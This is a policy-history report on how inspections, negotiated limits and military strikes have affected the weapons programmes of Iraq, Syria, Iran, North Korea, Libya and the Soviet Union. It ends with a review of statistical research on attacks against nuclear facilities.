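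Long-term monitoring was meant to stop Iraq from restarting its banned weapons programmes. By the late 1990s UNSCOM was checking more than 300 places that could have made biological weapons, including breweries and pesticide plants, with 130 cameras at about 30 locations, according to CSIS, a Washington research institute. Iraq interrupted this work for 23 days in late 1997. When inspectors returned, they carried out more than 40 inspections in two weeks to re-establish what they knew. The IAEA then judged it "highly unlikely" that Iraq had done banned nuclear work during the gap, according to the United Nations' *IAEA Calls It 'Highly Unlikely' That Iraq Engaged in Proscribed Activities* (1997). The inspectors could account for the three weeks they had missed because they had good records of what was there before.

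### The weapons Iraq destroyed in secret

Fear of attack led Iraq to destroy weapons in secret. Mahmud Firaj Bilal, an Iraqi scientist, told American investigators after 2003 that the row over Kay's inspection in June 1991 had made the government fear a new war. He said it ordered him to destroy all its hidden chemical and biological munitions within 48 hours. When he objected that this was impossible, his superiors told him to use the air force and the missile troops to help. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for weapons after the invasion, reports that Iraq disclosed only some of this destruction to UNSCOM, in March 1992.

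The threat of force had therefore removed weapons that neither bombers nor inspectors had found. But Iraq destroyed them without witnesses, in breach of the ceasefire terms, and either kept poor records or hid its records. According to Britain's Iraq Inquiry, an official investigation of the 2003 war, this secret destruction was the main reason UNSCOM could not account for 550 shells filled with mustard gas and some 16,000 empty munitions. Inspectors could have confirmed the destruction if they had watched it, but afterwards they could not easily count the fragments in a desert pit or prove that nothing had gone missing on the way there.

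New evidence sometimes widened the gaps in the accounting of Iraq's weapons. In 1998 inspectors at Iraq's air force headquarters found a document showing that Iraq had overstated how many chemical bombs it dropped on Iran in the 1980s. The Washington Institute noted that several thousand bombs and 700 tons of agent might therefore have remained. Iraq was not hiding them, though its record of lying made the suspicion reasonable.

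Iraq's nuclear programme was accounted for much more fully. From 1996 the IAEA and UNSCOM jointly inspected sites that had equipment usable in a weapons programme. They made more than 40 visits and found no sign of banned activity, according to the IAEA (1997).

### Why did the inspections end in 1998?

Threats of force, and occasionally small attacks, repeatedly kept the inspections going. Iraq blocked UN flights in January 1993 and relented within days of American air and missile strikes, including the one on Zaafaraniyah. In February 1998, with American forces ready to bomb, it agreed to let inspectors into presidential compounds. It stopped cooperating again that autumn and backed down in November, when American aircraft were already on their way.

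By then Iraq had less to gain from complying. In 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, had said that sanctions should not end merely because Iraq gave up its weapons. In October 1998 a new American law made supporting Saddam's removal national policy. Under Resolution 687, Iraq was to regain its oil trade in return for disarming, but Saddam could now reasonably doubt that the United States would ever allow this. He also risked little by not complying, because France, Russia and China were tired of the sanctions.

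Iraq had long accused UNSCOM of spying for its enemies, and this was partly true. American newspapers reported in January 1999 that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on Saddam's security services. UNSCOM had its own reason to listen to them, since the organisations that guarded Saddam also ran the effort to hide weapons. But the same information could help someone kill Saddam or bomb his guards. Even honest inspectors could not have fully solved this problem, because they needed intelligence that governments could also use for a war.

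On 15 December 1998 UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was still not cooperating fully. The inspectors left the next day, and the United States and Britain began four days of bombing that hit about 100 targets. Only a small share of these were places where Iraq could have made banned weapons, and others belonged to the security services. The bombing did significant damage to some of the missile plants. Iraq then refused to let the inspectors back. The threat of bombing had often secured their return before, but the United States had now carried it out.

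Iraq had been obstructing inspections for months, so the bombing was not the sole cause of the break. Without the attack, UNSCOM might have stayed in Baghdad with little access, but even limited access would have kept cameras running and inspectors in the factories.

### From missing records to an invasion

After the inspectors left, Western governments relied more on satellites, defectors and evidence of suspicious purchases, and tended to assume that unaccounted weapons still existed. Specialists had good reason to worry. According to a Newswise (2002) summary of their concerns, Iraq had never handed over two completed bomb designs, and outsiders learned of them from defectors only after 1998. Some much more alarming claims turned out to be false. According to the Washington Institute, intelligence in 1998 had suggested that Iraq was hiding all the parts for three nuclear bombs except the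 fissile material.

In November 2002, with an American army gathering in the Gulf, Iraq let inspectors return. UNMOVIC, which had replaced UNSCOM, carried out 731 inspections in less than four months and supervised the destruction of about 70 missiles that exceeded the range limit. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The threat of invasion had again led Iraq to admit inspectors, and they were getting answers. But the United States and Britain doubted that Iraq would ever cooperate fully, and they could not keep an army waiting in the desert indefinitely. They invaded on 20 March.

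The Iraq Survey Group found a few old chemical shells but no stockpile. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and ended its nuclear programme that year. Saddam still wanted to keep some ability to make weapons again. Iraq had kept experts from the old chemical programme and could buy forbidden goods despite sanctions, but the group found no evidence that it had bought ingredients in bulk this way.

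The invasion was meant to keep dangerous technology under control, but it let some of that technology go missing. The United States barred the IAEA's monitors from returning, so the agency could no longer keep track of precision equipment it had monitored for years. By October 2004, satellite photographs showed that whole buildings linked to the old nuclear programme had disappeared, along with the equipment inside, according to RFE/RL.

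### Syria surrenders its declared chemicals

On 21 August 2013 rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a group of suburbs near Damascus. They killed more than 1,400 people by the American government's count, though other estimates are lower. Barack Obama had warned Syria not to use chemical weapons. He prepared to strike, then asked Congress for approval, which it seemed likely to refuse. Russia proposed that Syria hand over its chemical weapons as an alternative to a strike.

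Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, on 14 September. Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) says it did so under Russian and American pressure, to avoid the threatened air strikes. The threat was probably necessary, since Syria had until recently not admitted having the weapons. Russia's part mattered too, because Assad depended on Moscow and the deal let him stay in power if he gave up the weapons.

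Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Ships had taken them out of the country by June 2014, and specialists destroyed them at sea and in several other countries. Bombing the chemicals would not have been safe, because an explosion in a store of nerve agent can spread the poison. The operation took place during a civil war, so supervised removal does not require peace or military occupation.

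But the OPCW had destroyed what Syria chose to declare, and the declaration was incomplete. Since 2014 the OPCW has raised 26 questions about missing or inconsistent information and resolved only seven, according to Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy*. Investigators found that government forces kept attacking people with sarin and chlorine. Chlorine was especially hard to control because it has civilian uses, and Syria could legally keep it for those. The Security Council had given inspectors the right to search any site, but they never searched Syria as widely as UNSCOM had searched Iraq.

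### The strikes of 2017 and 2018

In April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. Three days later the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base it said the attack had come from. Syrian aircraft were using the base again within a day or so. A year later, after a chlorine attack killed 43 people in Douma, the United States, Britain and France attacked three sites they linked to the chemical programme. One was a research centre at Barzah, which OPCW inspectors had visited in 2017 without reporting any banned activity.

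Chemical attacks continued after the first strike, but the second may have done more to stop them. The OPCW's investigators have not blamed the government for any attack after Douma, though the United States alleged one with chlorine in May 2019. Assad may have feared a heavier strike, but he was also winning the war by 2018 and had fewer besieged towns left to attack.

The strikes did little to disarm Syria. The attackers hit three chemical sites in 2018, but Syria had declared 26, and the OPCW later received information suggesting that more than 100 others may have been involved in the programme. Some of those will turn out to be irrelevant, and the strikes were meant to punish and deter, so they could not be expected to eliminate the programme. They also did not improve the inspectors' access. OPCW staff were arriving in Damascus to investigate Douma when the missiles fell, and could not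 reach the site until a week later. In 2021 the treaty's members suspended Syria's voting rights, which also failed to produce a full declaration.

### Since the fall of Assad

Assad's fall in December 2024 gave inspectors much better access than either the threat of 2013 or the later strikes. Within days, Israel bombed military sites across Syria, including some it linked to chemical weapons, because it feared that armed groups might seize them. The head of the OPCW warned that such strikes could spread contamination and destroy evidence. Israel's concern was reasonable, as nobody could yet be sure who would control the sites. But the new government soon invited inspectors in, and its representative later listed outside attacks on suspected sites, along with mines and secrecy, among the obstacles to their work.

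By January 2026 OPCW teams had visited 23 sites in eight trips and found at least two that Syria perhaps should have declared, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. The OPCW has kept staff in the country continuously since November 2025, and in May 2026 they found a large quantity of undeclared weapons. The OPCW has confirmed the discovery of undeclared munitions and materials, but the detailed count comes from Syria's representative, who reported more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, ingredients for sarin, and equipment for mixing and storing chemicals.

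In June Syria declared another production plant, and in July the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. The bombs were empty, so this removed no poison. The government says it has handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents and helped inspectors interview witnesses, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). Inspectors found more suspected production equipment in early November.

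The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026) reports that Russia's UN ambassador accused the OPCW of trying to pin crimes on the former government and said Moscow had "reasonable doubts" about its findings. Syria's new rulers do have an interest in exposing Assad's crimes, but inspectors can now examine the munitions themselves, which they could not do when Assad's government was hiding them.

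The work is slow even with a willing host. Some of the people who ran the programme have fled, some sites are mined, and 19 of the OPCW's 26 questions are still open. If Assad had let them, inspectors might have answered more of these questions in 2014, when the people and the records were still in place.

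## How well have negotiated limits held?

Agreements with Iran, North Korea and Libya stopped nearly all the nuclear work that inspectors could see. Iran stayed within tight limits on enrichment for three and a half years, including the last year, after the United States had pulled out of the deal. North Korea froze its plutonium plants for eight years, but it worked secretly on enrichment for part of that time. Libya gave up its nuclear equipment for good. A ban without inspectors can fail completely, as it did when the Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons and then ran the largest such programme in history.

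### What Iran agreed to in 2015

In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany, accepting limits on its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. The limits took effect on 16 January 2016. By then, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Iran had got rid of 98 per cent of its uranium stockpile and removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, about two-thirds of its total. The bombing of 2025 may have disabled more centrifuges, but in 2016 inspectors knew where the removed ones were. Iran stored them in a hall at Natanz under IAEA surveillance and was allowed to use them only to replace others that broke.

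Iran also had to fill the core vessel of its unfinished heavy-water reactor at Khondab, usually called Arak, with concrete. A redesigned reactor would have produced less than a kilogram of plutonium-239 in each cycle of about 250 days, and all its spent fuel was to leave the country.

The limits in EEAS's *Annex I*, the nuclear section of the deal, ran for different periods.

| Limit or inspection right | Length | End date if the deal had lasted |
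|---|---|---|
| At most 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges enriching uranium | 10 years | January 2026 |
| Enrichment to no more than 3.67 per cent | 15 years | January 2031 |
| At most 300 kg of uranium gas at that level | 15 years | January 2031 |
| No enrichment at Fordow and no plutonium separation | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Daily access for inspectors to Natanz on request | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Surveillance of centrifuge rotors and bellows | 20 years | January 2036 |
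| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years | January 2041 |

The Obama administration estimated that the deal lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year. A rough calculation supports the one-year figure. An IR-1 centrifuge does a little less than one separative work unit a year, and enriching enough natural uranium for a bomb takes about 5,000 units, so 5,060 IR-1s would have needed more than a year. Using the permitted stock of enriched uranium would have shortened that time, but the stock held less than a third of the uranium-235 needed for one bomb.

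Breakout time applies to a state that uses its known plants, where inspectors would notice. To build a bomb in secret, Iran would also have needed unrecorded ore, a hidden plant to turn it into gas, and centrifuges made from parts that inspectors had not counted. Because inspectors monitored the whole chain, this was much harder than hiding a single building.

If the IAEA suspected undeclared work somewhere, Iran had 14 days to resolve its concerns. A commission of eight members then had seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had three days to do it. Five votes were enough, so the United States, the European Union, Britain, France and Germany could outvote Iran, Russia and China. Critics objected that 24 days gave Iran time to clean up a site. This was a fair objection for computers and small workshops, but uranium is hard to remove completely, as Syria's clean-up at al-Kibar had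 shown.

### American withdrawal and the expiry dates

The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal. Iran slightly exceeded the 130-tonne limit on heavy water twice in 2016 and shipped the excess abroad. But it had kept a large archive of its old weapons research that would help it build a bomb. Israeli agents stole the archive from a warehouse in Tehran in early 2018.

Donald Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran stayed within the main limits for another year while European governments tried, with little success, to preserve its trade. In July 2019 it exceeded the limits on stockpile and enrichment level, and that November it resumed enrichment at Fordow. In early 2021 the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, estimated the breakout time at three or four months. Two years later a senior Pentagon official told Congress it was about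 12 days.

The deal had let the IAEA count Iran's centrifuges and their parts. According to The Korea Times, the agency lost track of them after the deal collapsed. So the centrifuges were already hard to trace before the 2025 bombing of Natanz.

Critics of the deal said it only postponed the problem. The cap on centrifuges would have ended in January 2026, and Iran could have started producing complete advanced centrifuges of two types, up to 200 of each a year. Obama conceded in 2015 that by about the thirteenth year the breakout time might shrink almost to nothing. Iran could then have moved close to a bomb without breaking the agreement.

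But the limits on stockpile and enrichment level would still apply today and for four more years, and Iran would have no uranium enriched to 60 per cent that could go missing. Some other provisions of the deal had no end date, including a ban on computer models of nuclear explosions. An attack also only postpones the problem, unless the target gives up, and without a schedule other governments don't know how long they have to negotiate something better.

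### North Korea's eight-year freeze

The Agreed Framework of October 1994 ended the crisis in which the United States had planned to bomb Yongbyon. North Korea agreed to freeze its working reactor, its reprocessing plant and two larger reactors under construction. IAEA inspectors were to monitor the freeze, which was to take full effect within a month. North Korea also agreed to store the spent fuel rods safely, without extracting their plutonium, and eventually to allow their removal from the country.

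In return, the United States promised to arrange two light-water reactors with a total output of about 2,000 megawatts by a target date of 2003. Such reactors are less convenient for making bomb material, and North Korea would have had to buy their fuel abroad. An international consortium, funded mostly by South Korea, was to build them. North Korea would also receive heavy fuel oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year, to replace the electricity it gave up, according to Atomic Archive's *Agreed Framework* (1994). The two governments also promised to reduce barriers to trade and move towards normal relations.

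The agreement postponed the dispute that had started the crisis, which was over how much plutonium North Korea had already produced. North Korea did not have to account fully for that plutonium until a significant part of the reactor project was complete, though it had to do so before key nuclear components were delivered. This gave it a reason to cooperate later, but in the meantime inspectors could not determine whether it had hidden enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

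Both sides fell short of their commitments. Some oil arrived late, and the consortium did not pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002. North Korea had secretly begun work on enrichment in the mid- or late 1990s. The encyclopaedia article *Agreed Framework* quotes Joel Wit, who coordinated the State Department's work on the deal, as saying that American officials had known of the cheating since 1998.

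In October 2002 American officials confronted North Korea about a suspected secret program to enrich uranium. They said the North Koreans had admitted to it, which North Korea later denied. The consortium supplying North Korea with fuel oil under the 1994 agreement stopped the shipments. In December North Korea expelled the inspectors and prepared to restart the Yongbyon reactor, which it had shut down under the agreement. The next month it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006.

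The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* describes the freeze as a temporary success, but part of its effect was permanent, because two unfinished reactors decayed during the freeze and North Korea never completed them. The CIA estimated in 2002 that they would have produced about 275 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for more than 30 bombs by the IAEA's threshold of eight kilograms each. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's Belfer Center brief cites the agreement as evidence that engagement contains a programme like North Korea's better than isolation does.

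The freeze did not change what North Korea's leaders wanted, as their enrichment work shows. But the American response to the cheating made the danger more urgent. Enrichment still needed years of work, whereas the spent fuel rods already contained enough plutonium for several bombs. When the agreement collapsed over enrichment, North Korea was able to use the plutonium, and its first test was of a plutonium bomb. American officials had reason to object to supplying oil to a government that was cheating them, but they could not stop the shipments without losing the freeze.

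### Why did Libya disarm?

Libya renounced its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles on 19 December 2003, nine months after the invasion of Iraq and six days after American soldiers captured Saddam Hussein. The order of events only partly supports George W. Bush and his vice-president, Dick Cheney, who credited the war for Libya's decision.

An earlier attack had made Muammar Gaddafi more determined to get a nuclear bomb. In April 1986, after Libyan-backed terrorists attacked a nightclub in West Berlin, American aircraft bombed Libyan military sites and one of his homes. *They Will Laugh at Us*, a study of Libyan views of Western pressure, finds that he first wanted a bomb for prestige and to offset Israel's, but after the raid wanted one to deter the United States. The raid did not target nuclear sites, so it could strengthen his resolve without slowing Libya's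 nuclear work.

Sanctions did more to make Qaddafi negotiate. By 2003 Libya was producing half as much oil as at its peak in the 1970s, and a quarter of its workforce was unemployed. But for years it could not tell what would get the sanctions lifted. It tried to offer its nuclear programme to Washington before the UN imposed sanctions in 1992, and got a cool response. American politicians were under pressure from the families of those killed when Libyan agents blew up an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988.

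In 1998 Britain and the United States separated the Lockerbie dispute from the dispute over Libya's weapons. UN sanctions would end once Libya had settled the Lockerbie case, and American sanctions would end if it gave up its weapons. Libya handed over two suspects in April 1999. In secret talks that May, almost four years before the invasion of Iraq, it offered to end its weapons programmes, according to the chief American negotiator, quoted in Jentleson and Whytock's *Who “Won” Libya?*. The Americans wanted to settle the Lockerbie case first.

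Gaddafi still kept buying equipment. After the attacks of September 2001 he took American threats more seriously, and within months he paid between $100 million and $200 million for a complete plant with 10,000 centrifuges. The seller was A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who ran a black market in nuclear technology. A frightened leader may want both a deal and a bomb, in case the deal is a trap.

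In March 2003 Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and his intelligence chief, Musa Kusa, told British intelligence that they wanted to clear the air. A British official took the message to Washington as the Iraq war began, according to Tobey (2017), in *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case*. So the approach came before the invasion, but after American troops had massed for it. Few officials knew of the talks that followed. The secrecy spared Gaddafi embarrassment and kept out American hard-liners who might have wrecked a settlement that left him in power.

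The talks with Libya were stalled over verification until 3 October 2003, when the Americans and their allies diverted the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship, to the Italian port of Taranto. Five containers described as "used machine parts" held thousands of centrifuge components bound for Libya. Four days later a British officer presented the evidence in Tripoli, and the Libyans agreed to a visit by experts.

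The seizure did not start the negotiations, as an American intelligence official quoted by the Arms Control Association pointed out, but it made a partial confession much less useful to Gaddafi. Even so, the Libyans kept hiding things until the British and Americans showed them more intelligence in November. *They Will Laugh at Us* argues that Saddam's capture made Gaddafi hesitate over the deal. Tony Blair telephoned him on 18 December and promised that Britain and the United States would respond well to a clear statement.

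In early 2004 American and British teams removed two tons of uranium gas, a conversion plant and parts for thousands of centrifuges from Libya. Inspection is far easier when a state wants to disarm, and the head of the removal operation said the Libyans almost always took him where he asked to go. But after Gaddafi's fall in 2011, the interim government found several hundred munitions filled with mustard agent that he had never declared.

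Nobody can say how much the agreement delayed a Libyan bomb. Libya had only one working cascade, with just nine centrifuges, and had not tested its machines with uranium. *They Will Laugh at Us* quotes Braut-Hegghammer's description of the project as "a plan" rather than "a program", but says Libya's leaders believed they were only a few years from a weapon.

### What Gaddafi's fall taught others

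In 2011 the United States and its European allies intervened in a Libyan uprising. Soon after the bombing started in March, North Korea's foreign ministry said that Libya's disarmament had been a trick to leave the country open to invasion (PRI 2011). Rebels killed Gaddafi that October. Libya had asked for a formal guarantee in 2003 but did not get one, according to the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, so the Western governments did not break one by intervening.

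Libya's fate may have made giving up nuclear weapons look more foolish to North Korea, but it cannot explain why North Korea built them, because the country had already tested two. Castelli argues in *Lessons from Libya's Nuclear Disarmament 20 Years On* that the behaviour of the major nuclear powers has made other states less likely to disarm voluntarily.

Libya's disarmament looked like a success in 2011 to the governments that had arranged it. The Council on Foreign Relations reports a South Korean's remark that North Korea's leaders would threaten to use their weapons if their state were collapsing, a problem the world had "been spared in Libya". The intervention was easier because Gaddafi had disarmed, so other leaders would see it as a warning.

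### A treaty without inspectors

The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, and Britain proposed a treaty to ban them everywhere. The British draft prohibited research and provided for on-site inspections. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg 2014) recounts how American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, months after the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme.

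The Soviet programme grew to include 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, many of them under Biopreparat, an organisation that was civilian in name only. Seven or eight plants were ready to start making thousands of tons of agent within a year of receiving an order. By 1990 Soviet scientists had tested 13 agents for use as weapons.

Other governments could not follow up clues that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Firm evidence of the programme came only in October 1989, when the director of a Soviet laboratory defected to Britain. American and British leaders and officials raised it with Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as 15 times over the next two years, but Gorbachev, who knew about the programme,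 denied it.

In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet biological weapons programme had existed and promised to abolish it. Russia also agreed to open its military laboratories to visits, but its negotiators dragged out the talks on the details, which ended in 1996. Three of the laboratories were still closed to visitors when Leitenberg wrote in 2014. Foreigners did get into the Biopreparat sites, because the United States and Europe were funding their conversion to civilian work.

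The lack of inspections also hurt the side that complied. Until 1971 an American double agent told the Soviet Union that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. Leitenberg doubts that this influenced the Soviet decision, but the United States had no agreed way to prove the story false.

Inspections would have made a programme of this size much harder to hide, though they might not have stopped it. For four years, Iraq hid its biological weapons from inspectors who could go anywhere without notice. The same equipment can make vaccines or weapons, and a laboratory can regrow bacteria from a small sample, so inspectors cannot check compliance by measuring quantities of material, as they can with uranium. Bombing the laboratories was not a realistic alternative against a country with thousands of nuclear warheads.

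### Do agreements need the threat of force?

Iran, North Korea and Libya all agreed to limits after other countries had threatened or prepared to attack them, and Syria gave up its declared chemicals in 2013 to avoid American strikes. Supporters of military pressure argue that diplomacy succeeds only because of the threat of force. Such threats probably helped in all these cases, most clearly in Syria's.

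Threats alone have a poor record, however. Libya expanded its programme after the 1986 bombing and again after September 2001. Iran faced harsher sanctions and more open threats after 2018 than in 2015, but it enriched more uranium, and to higher levels. The United States had increased the pressure while withdrawing the reward for restraint.

A leader will give in to a threat only if he expects to be safe afterwards. *They Will Laugh at Us* finds that Libya resisted from 1986 to 1998 because it correctly believed that the United States wanted to overthrow Gaddafi whatever he did about his weapons. Even after that aim changed, Washington needed years to convince him that it had. Jentleson and Whytock likewise find that pressure worked once the demand was for new policies rather than a new government. They count American force as one factor, alongside sanctions, intelligence and reassurance,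 but "probably not the most important one".

These requirements conflict. Massing an army makes a threat to invade more believable but a promise not to invade less so. Carrying out an attack can also end its usefulness as a threat, as happened in Iraq in December 1998.

Some states have accepted limits without facing an attack. In 1991 Argentina and Brazil, which had both built enrichment plants in secret, set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear sites. But both had new civilian governments that no longer much wanted a bomb. The states willing to sign agreements may be the ones that were easiest to stop, which is a weakness in the whole record. Libya's programme was struggling, and American intelligence believed that Iran had halted its weapons work 12 years before the deal. North Korea was a harder case, and its agreement held only at the places inspectors watched.

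### Years of restraint and years of delay

North Korea's freeze lasted eight years, and Iran's compliance lasted three and a half. The United States estimated that the bombing of June 2025 delayed Iran's nuclear program by one to two years. These figures don't show that the agreements worked several times better than the bombing.

Years of verified restraint count the time during which inspectors checked and found that a state was keeping its promise. They do not show what the state would have done without the promise, whereas an estimate of delay depends on a guess about what would otherwise have happened.

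A freeze can delay a country's first weapon by more or less time than the freeze itself lasts. If North Korea had separated the plutonium in its fuel rods in 1994, it might have tested a bomb about a decade earlier than it did, so the delay could be longer than the freeze. But if it had already hidden enough plutonium for a bomb, the freeze may have limited the size of its arsenal without delaying its first weapon.

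Iran's breakout time was two or three months before the deal and three or four months in early 2021. By that measure, its programme was roughly where it had been five and a half years earlier. Iran had complied for only three and a half of those years, but it then needed time to rebuild what it had given up. This was a delay to Iran's enrichment capacity, not to a bomb. Iran had also kept testing better centrifuges, as the deal allowed, and these later helped it move faster.

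The closest case to verified restraint after an attack is Iran, which appears to have stopped enriching uranium since June 2025, although no inspector has been able to verify this. By contrast, when Iran exceeded the negotiated stockpile limit in July 2019, inspectors weighed the uranium and reported the breach the same day.

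## What do the cases show when compared as a group?

Peacetime attacks on nuclear programmes have caused modest delays, and wartime attacks have delayed them less. States have mostly attacked enemies they had already fought. Both findings come from the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, who did the main statistical work on the subject, and both depend on very few cases. They also found that fear of retaliation does not deter attackers, which is hard to reconcile with what governments said when they decided not to attack.

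### Which programmes do states attack?

After Israel bombed al-Kibar in 2007, Fuhrmann and Kreps began collecting every known attack on another state's nuclear facilities since 1941, and attacks that governments had seriously considered. They counted a case as serious consideration if a leader or cabinet-level official authorised an attack that did not happen, asked another country to help with one, or argued for one in private.

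Some little-known attacks were considered but never carried out. According to Fuhrmann, Israel approached Iran in 1977, when the shah still ruled, about bombing Iraq's nuclear sites together. In the same decade the Soviet Union saw what looked like preparations for a nuclear test in South Africa and asked the United States to help attack one of the country's main nuclear plants, but the United States was not interested. South Africa built a few bombs and later dismantled them without having been attacked.

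In a statistical study of the years 1941 to 2000, Fuhrmann and Kreps found that a state was more likely to attack a nuclear programme, or to consider it, if the two countries had a history of violent conflict, if the target was highly autocratic, and if their foreign policies diverged. The estimate for violent conflict is 2.845, almost three times its standard error of 1.006, which measures how far the estimate might stray by chance. The effect is therefore unlikely to be an accident. Fox and colleagues reran the data and code in 2020 and got the same number, which confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test the judgements about which episodes belong in the data.

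Every non-nuclear state that was attacked was undemocratic, although democracies such as Australia, Britain, France and India also considered or built a bomb. Fuhrmann suggests that governments expect autocrats to be reckless with nuclear weapons because no parliament or court restrains them. But most of the targets were also the attacker's enemies for other reasons, and there were too few attacks to tell whether attackers feared a target because it was an autocracy or because it was an enemy. Pakistani officials also considered attacking India's nuclear sites in 1984, even though India was a democracy.

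In January 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps wrote that an attack on Iran was less likely than press coverage implied, because Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war. Israel attacked 13 years later, after the two countries had bombarded each other in 2024. This fits their theory, though Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium had also grown in the meantime.

Sobek, Foster and Robison studied military conflict in general, not only attacks on nuclear plants, and found a link between conflict and nuclear weapons programmes. They argue that because a bomb would weaken its owner's rivals, those rivals have a reason to settle old disputes by force while they still have the advantage. The causation may also run partly the other way, because a state that expects a war has more reason to want a bomb.

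### Does the threat of retaliation deter attackers?

Fuhrmann and Kreps found that the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not make states less willing to attack. Several decisions not to attack seem to contradict this. Fuhrmann says in his later survey that the expected military consequences helped restrain the United States from bombing China and North Korea. He also reports that India dropped its raid on Pakistan's Kahuta enrichment plant partly for fear that "the international community would condemn us".

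Part of the explanation may be that the study covers attacks that were seriously considered as well as those carried out. American officials planned a strike on Yongbyon even though they knew it might start a war, but that risk may have stopped them from carrying it out.

It is also hard to separate the effect of retaliation from the effect of threat, because the states best able to hit back are often the ones whose bomb a rival would fear most. Fear of retaliation discourages an attack while fear of the bomb prompts one, so the two effects could cancel out in the statistics even if both were strong.

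The timing of the 2025 attack on Iran suggests that the threat of retaliation does affect decisions to attack. For decades Iran had threatened to answer a strike with its missiles and with allied armed groups such as Hezbollah in Lebanon. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) describes how these forces weakened during 2024. Israel attacked in June 2025, though other things had changed by then too, including the American president.

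Iran had also tried to use its nuclear programme as a deterrent. During the regional war that began in October 2023, its officials threatened for the first time to build nuclear weapons if their enemies crossed certain lines. Fuhrmann has argued elsewhere that such a threat can work if a state can make bomb material, has a lot at stake, and has not made it unmistakable that it wants a weapon. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* points out that Iran arguably met all these conditions. Israel and the United States attacked it anyway. By late 2024, according to the article, Iranian leaders probably saw the programme more as something to protect than as a means of threatening their enemies.

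### Did the attacks delay anything?

In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Kreps and Fuhrmann examined 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 and concluded that they were more useful than sceptics claimed but less so than advocates claimed. Peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime attacks did less, because bombers missed or planners did not know where the important plants were.

Some later writers are more negative. RUSI's *Nuclear Facilities as Targets of Military Attack*, published seven weeks before the 2025 attack on Iran, finds "significant limitations" in the record. Collins (2025) wrote after that attack that such strikes tend not to work (*Military strikes won’t keep Iran from becoming a nuclear state; diplomacy will*).

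The 16 attacks provide fewer than 16 independent tests of whether attacks work, because they all hit the programmes of four countries (Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria) and some hit the same plant again. Kreps and Fuhrmann count only two of them, Osirak and al-Kibar, as peacetime attacks, which leaves 14 for wartime.

The finding about peacetime attacks is therefore based on only two reactors, Osirak and al-Kibar. Historians still disagree about whether the Osirak raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or hastened it. If it hastened the bomb, al-Kibar is the only evidence that peacetime attacks cause delay.

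### Iraq's raids on Bushehr

Iraq's wartime raids on Bushehr, Iran's unfinished nuclear power station, may not have been attempts to stop Iran from building a bomb. Iraq first bombed the plant on 24 March 1984 and attacked it several more times over the next four years, despite an IAEA resolution, supported by Iran, against attacks on nuclear installations. The raids of November 1987 killed a West German reactor expert, and Iran said ten people died. West Germany declined to revive the project, but Russia eventually finished the plant, which began supplying electricity in 2011.

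Iran thus waited more than 20 years after the raids for its power station, although the 1979 revolution had already interrupted the work. But the raids had no obvious effect on how soon Iran could build a bomb. A power reactor of this kind is poorly suited to making weapon material, and Iran was meanwhile beginning to pursue uranium enrichment. In 1987 it obtained centrifuge designs from the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani who later supplied Libya.

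Fuhrmann describes Iraq's raids on Bushehr as part of a wider campaign against economic and industrial targets. But he and Kreps define an attack on a nuclear programme as one meant to delay a bomb. If Iraq's aim was to deprive Iran of electricity, the raids do not belong among the 16, and the average for wartime attacks includes raids that don't meet the definition.

### Early attacks and late ones

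Kreps and Fuhrmann conclude that the attacks that delayed a programme came well before the target was close to a bomb. But that is also when an attacker has the weakest case in international law and can expect the most condemnation.

Early attacks can also frighten off foreign suppliers. France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme after the Osirak raid, and Fuhrmann and Kreps count this as an indirect benefit of bombing. They warned in 2012 that Iran would be different, because it no longer depended as much on foreign help and could rebuild with its own experts.

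Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer hypothesises that attacks discourage new nuclear programmes but may spur on advanced ones, which leads to similar advice. In her Belfer Center brief, she recognises only three attacks that singled out nuclear facilities, at Vemork, Osirak and al-Kibar, so she had few cases to test the hypothesis on.

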